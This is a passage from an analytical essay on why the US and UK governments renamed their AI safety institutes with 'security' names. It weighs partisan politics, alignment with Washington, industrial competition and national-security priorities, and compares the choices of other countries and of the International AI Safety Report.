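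Lutnick's complaint also fits poorly with the idea that the word "safety" was the problem. He said people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and in the same statement promised that AI would meet national security standards. He didn't mention bias or blame the word "safety".

The change of government explains much of what happened in the United States. The institute was Biden's creation, and a White House *Fact Sheet* from June 2026 (The White House, 2026) credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as soon as he returned to office. An administration so opposed to Biden's policies might have renamed the institute whatever it was called. The explanation is weaker for Britain, where Labour had been in power for seven months and kept most of the institute's work. Kyle may have wanted a name that Washington would like,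 although the main evidence for this is the timing. Britain renamed its institute in the same week that it joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The government gave other reasons for refusing, including a lack of "practical clarity", but Kyle also praised American companies in his statement for taking security seriously.

Industrial competition best explains the parts of the American remit that have nothing to do with bias or catastrophe. In January 2025 Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). CAISI's tasks include resisting foreign rules that burden American companies and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. Britain had its own economic plan for AI, and Kyle argued that the country couldn't gain the benefits without reducing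 the risks. The network's announcement also presents public trust as a way to speed up adoption, much like the sales argument for filters.

The renamings also seem to reflect a real preference for national-security work. Kyle reported that the AI abilities most relevant to security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months, and he set up a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The American order on cyber testing is further evidence of this preference, though the renamed centre's small budget suggests that the American government would rather have other agencies do much of the work.

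Krueger's account therefore seems more convincing about how politicians talked than about what the institutes did afterwards. In Britain, the renaming most clearly hurt bias research, while work on loss of control continued. The word "security" may even have protected that work from politicians who disliked "safety", but nobody has shown this. The American list is less encouraging for people worried about catastrophe, because it has the centre focus on "demonstrable risks", and critics could say that nobody can demonstrate loss of control until it happens. "Covert, malicious behavior" appears on the list only as a danger in systems from rival countries.

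The word "safety" did not become a liability for every government. Canada, Singapore and Japan still have AI safety institutes, even though all three belong to the network that removed the word from its name. The *International AI Safety Report* kept its title for the 2026 edition, and Kyle used the previous edition to explain what an institute without "safety" in its name would do. The institutes' names also don't reliably describe their work. Slides from Japan's AI Safety Institute discuss protecting AI systems from cyberattacks, while Britain's AI Security Institute funds research on alignment.
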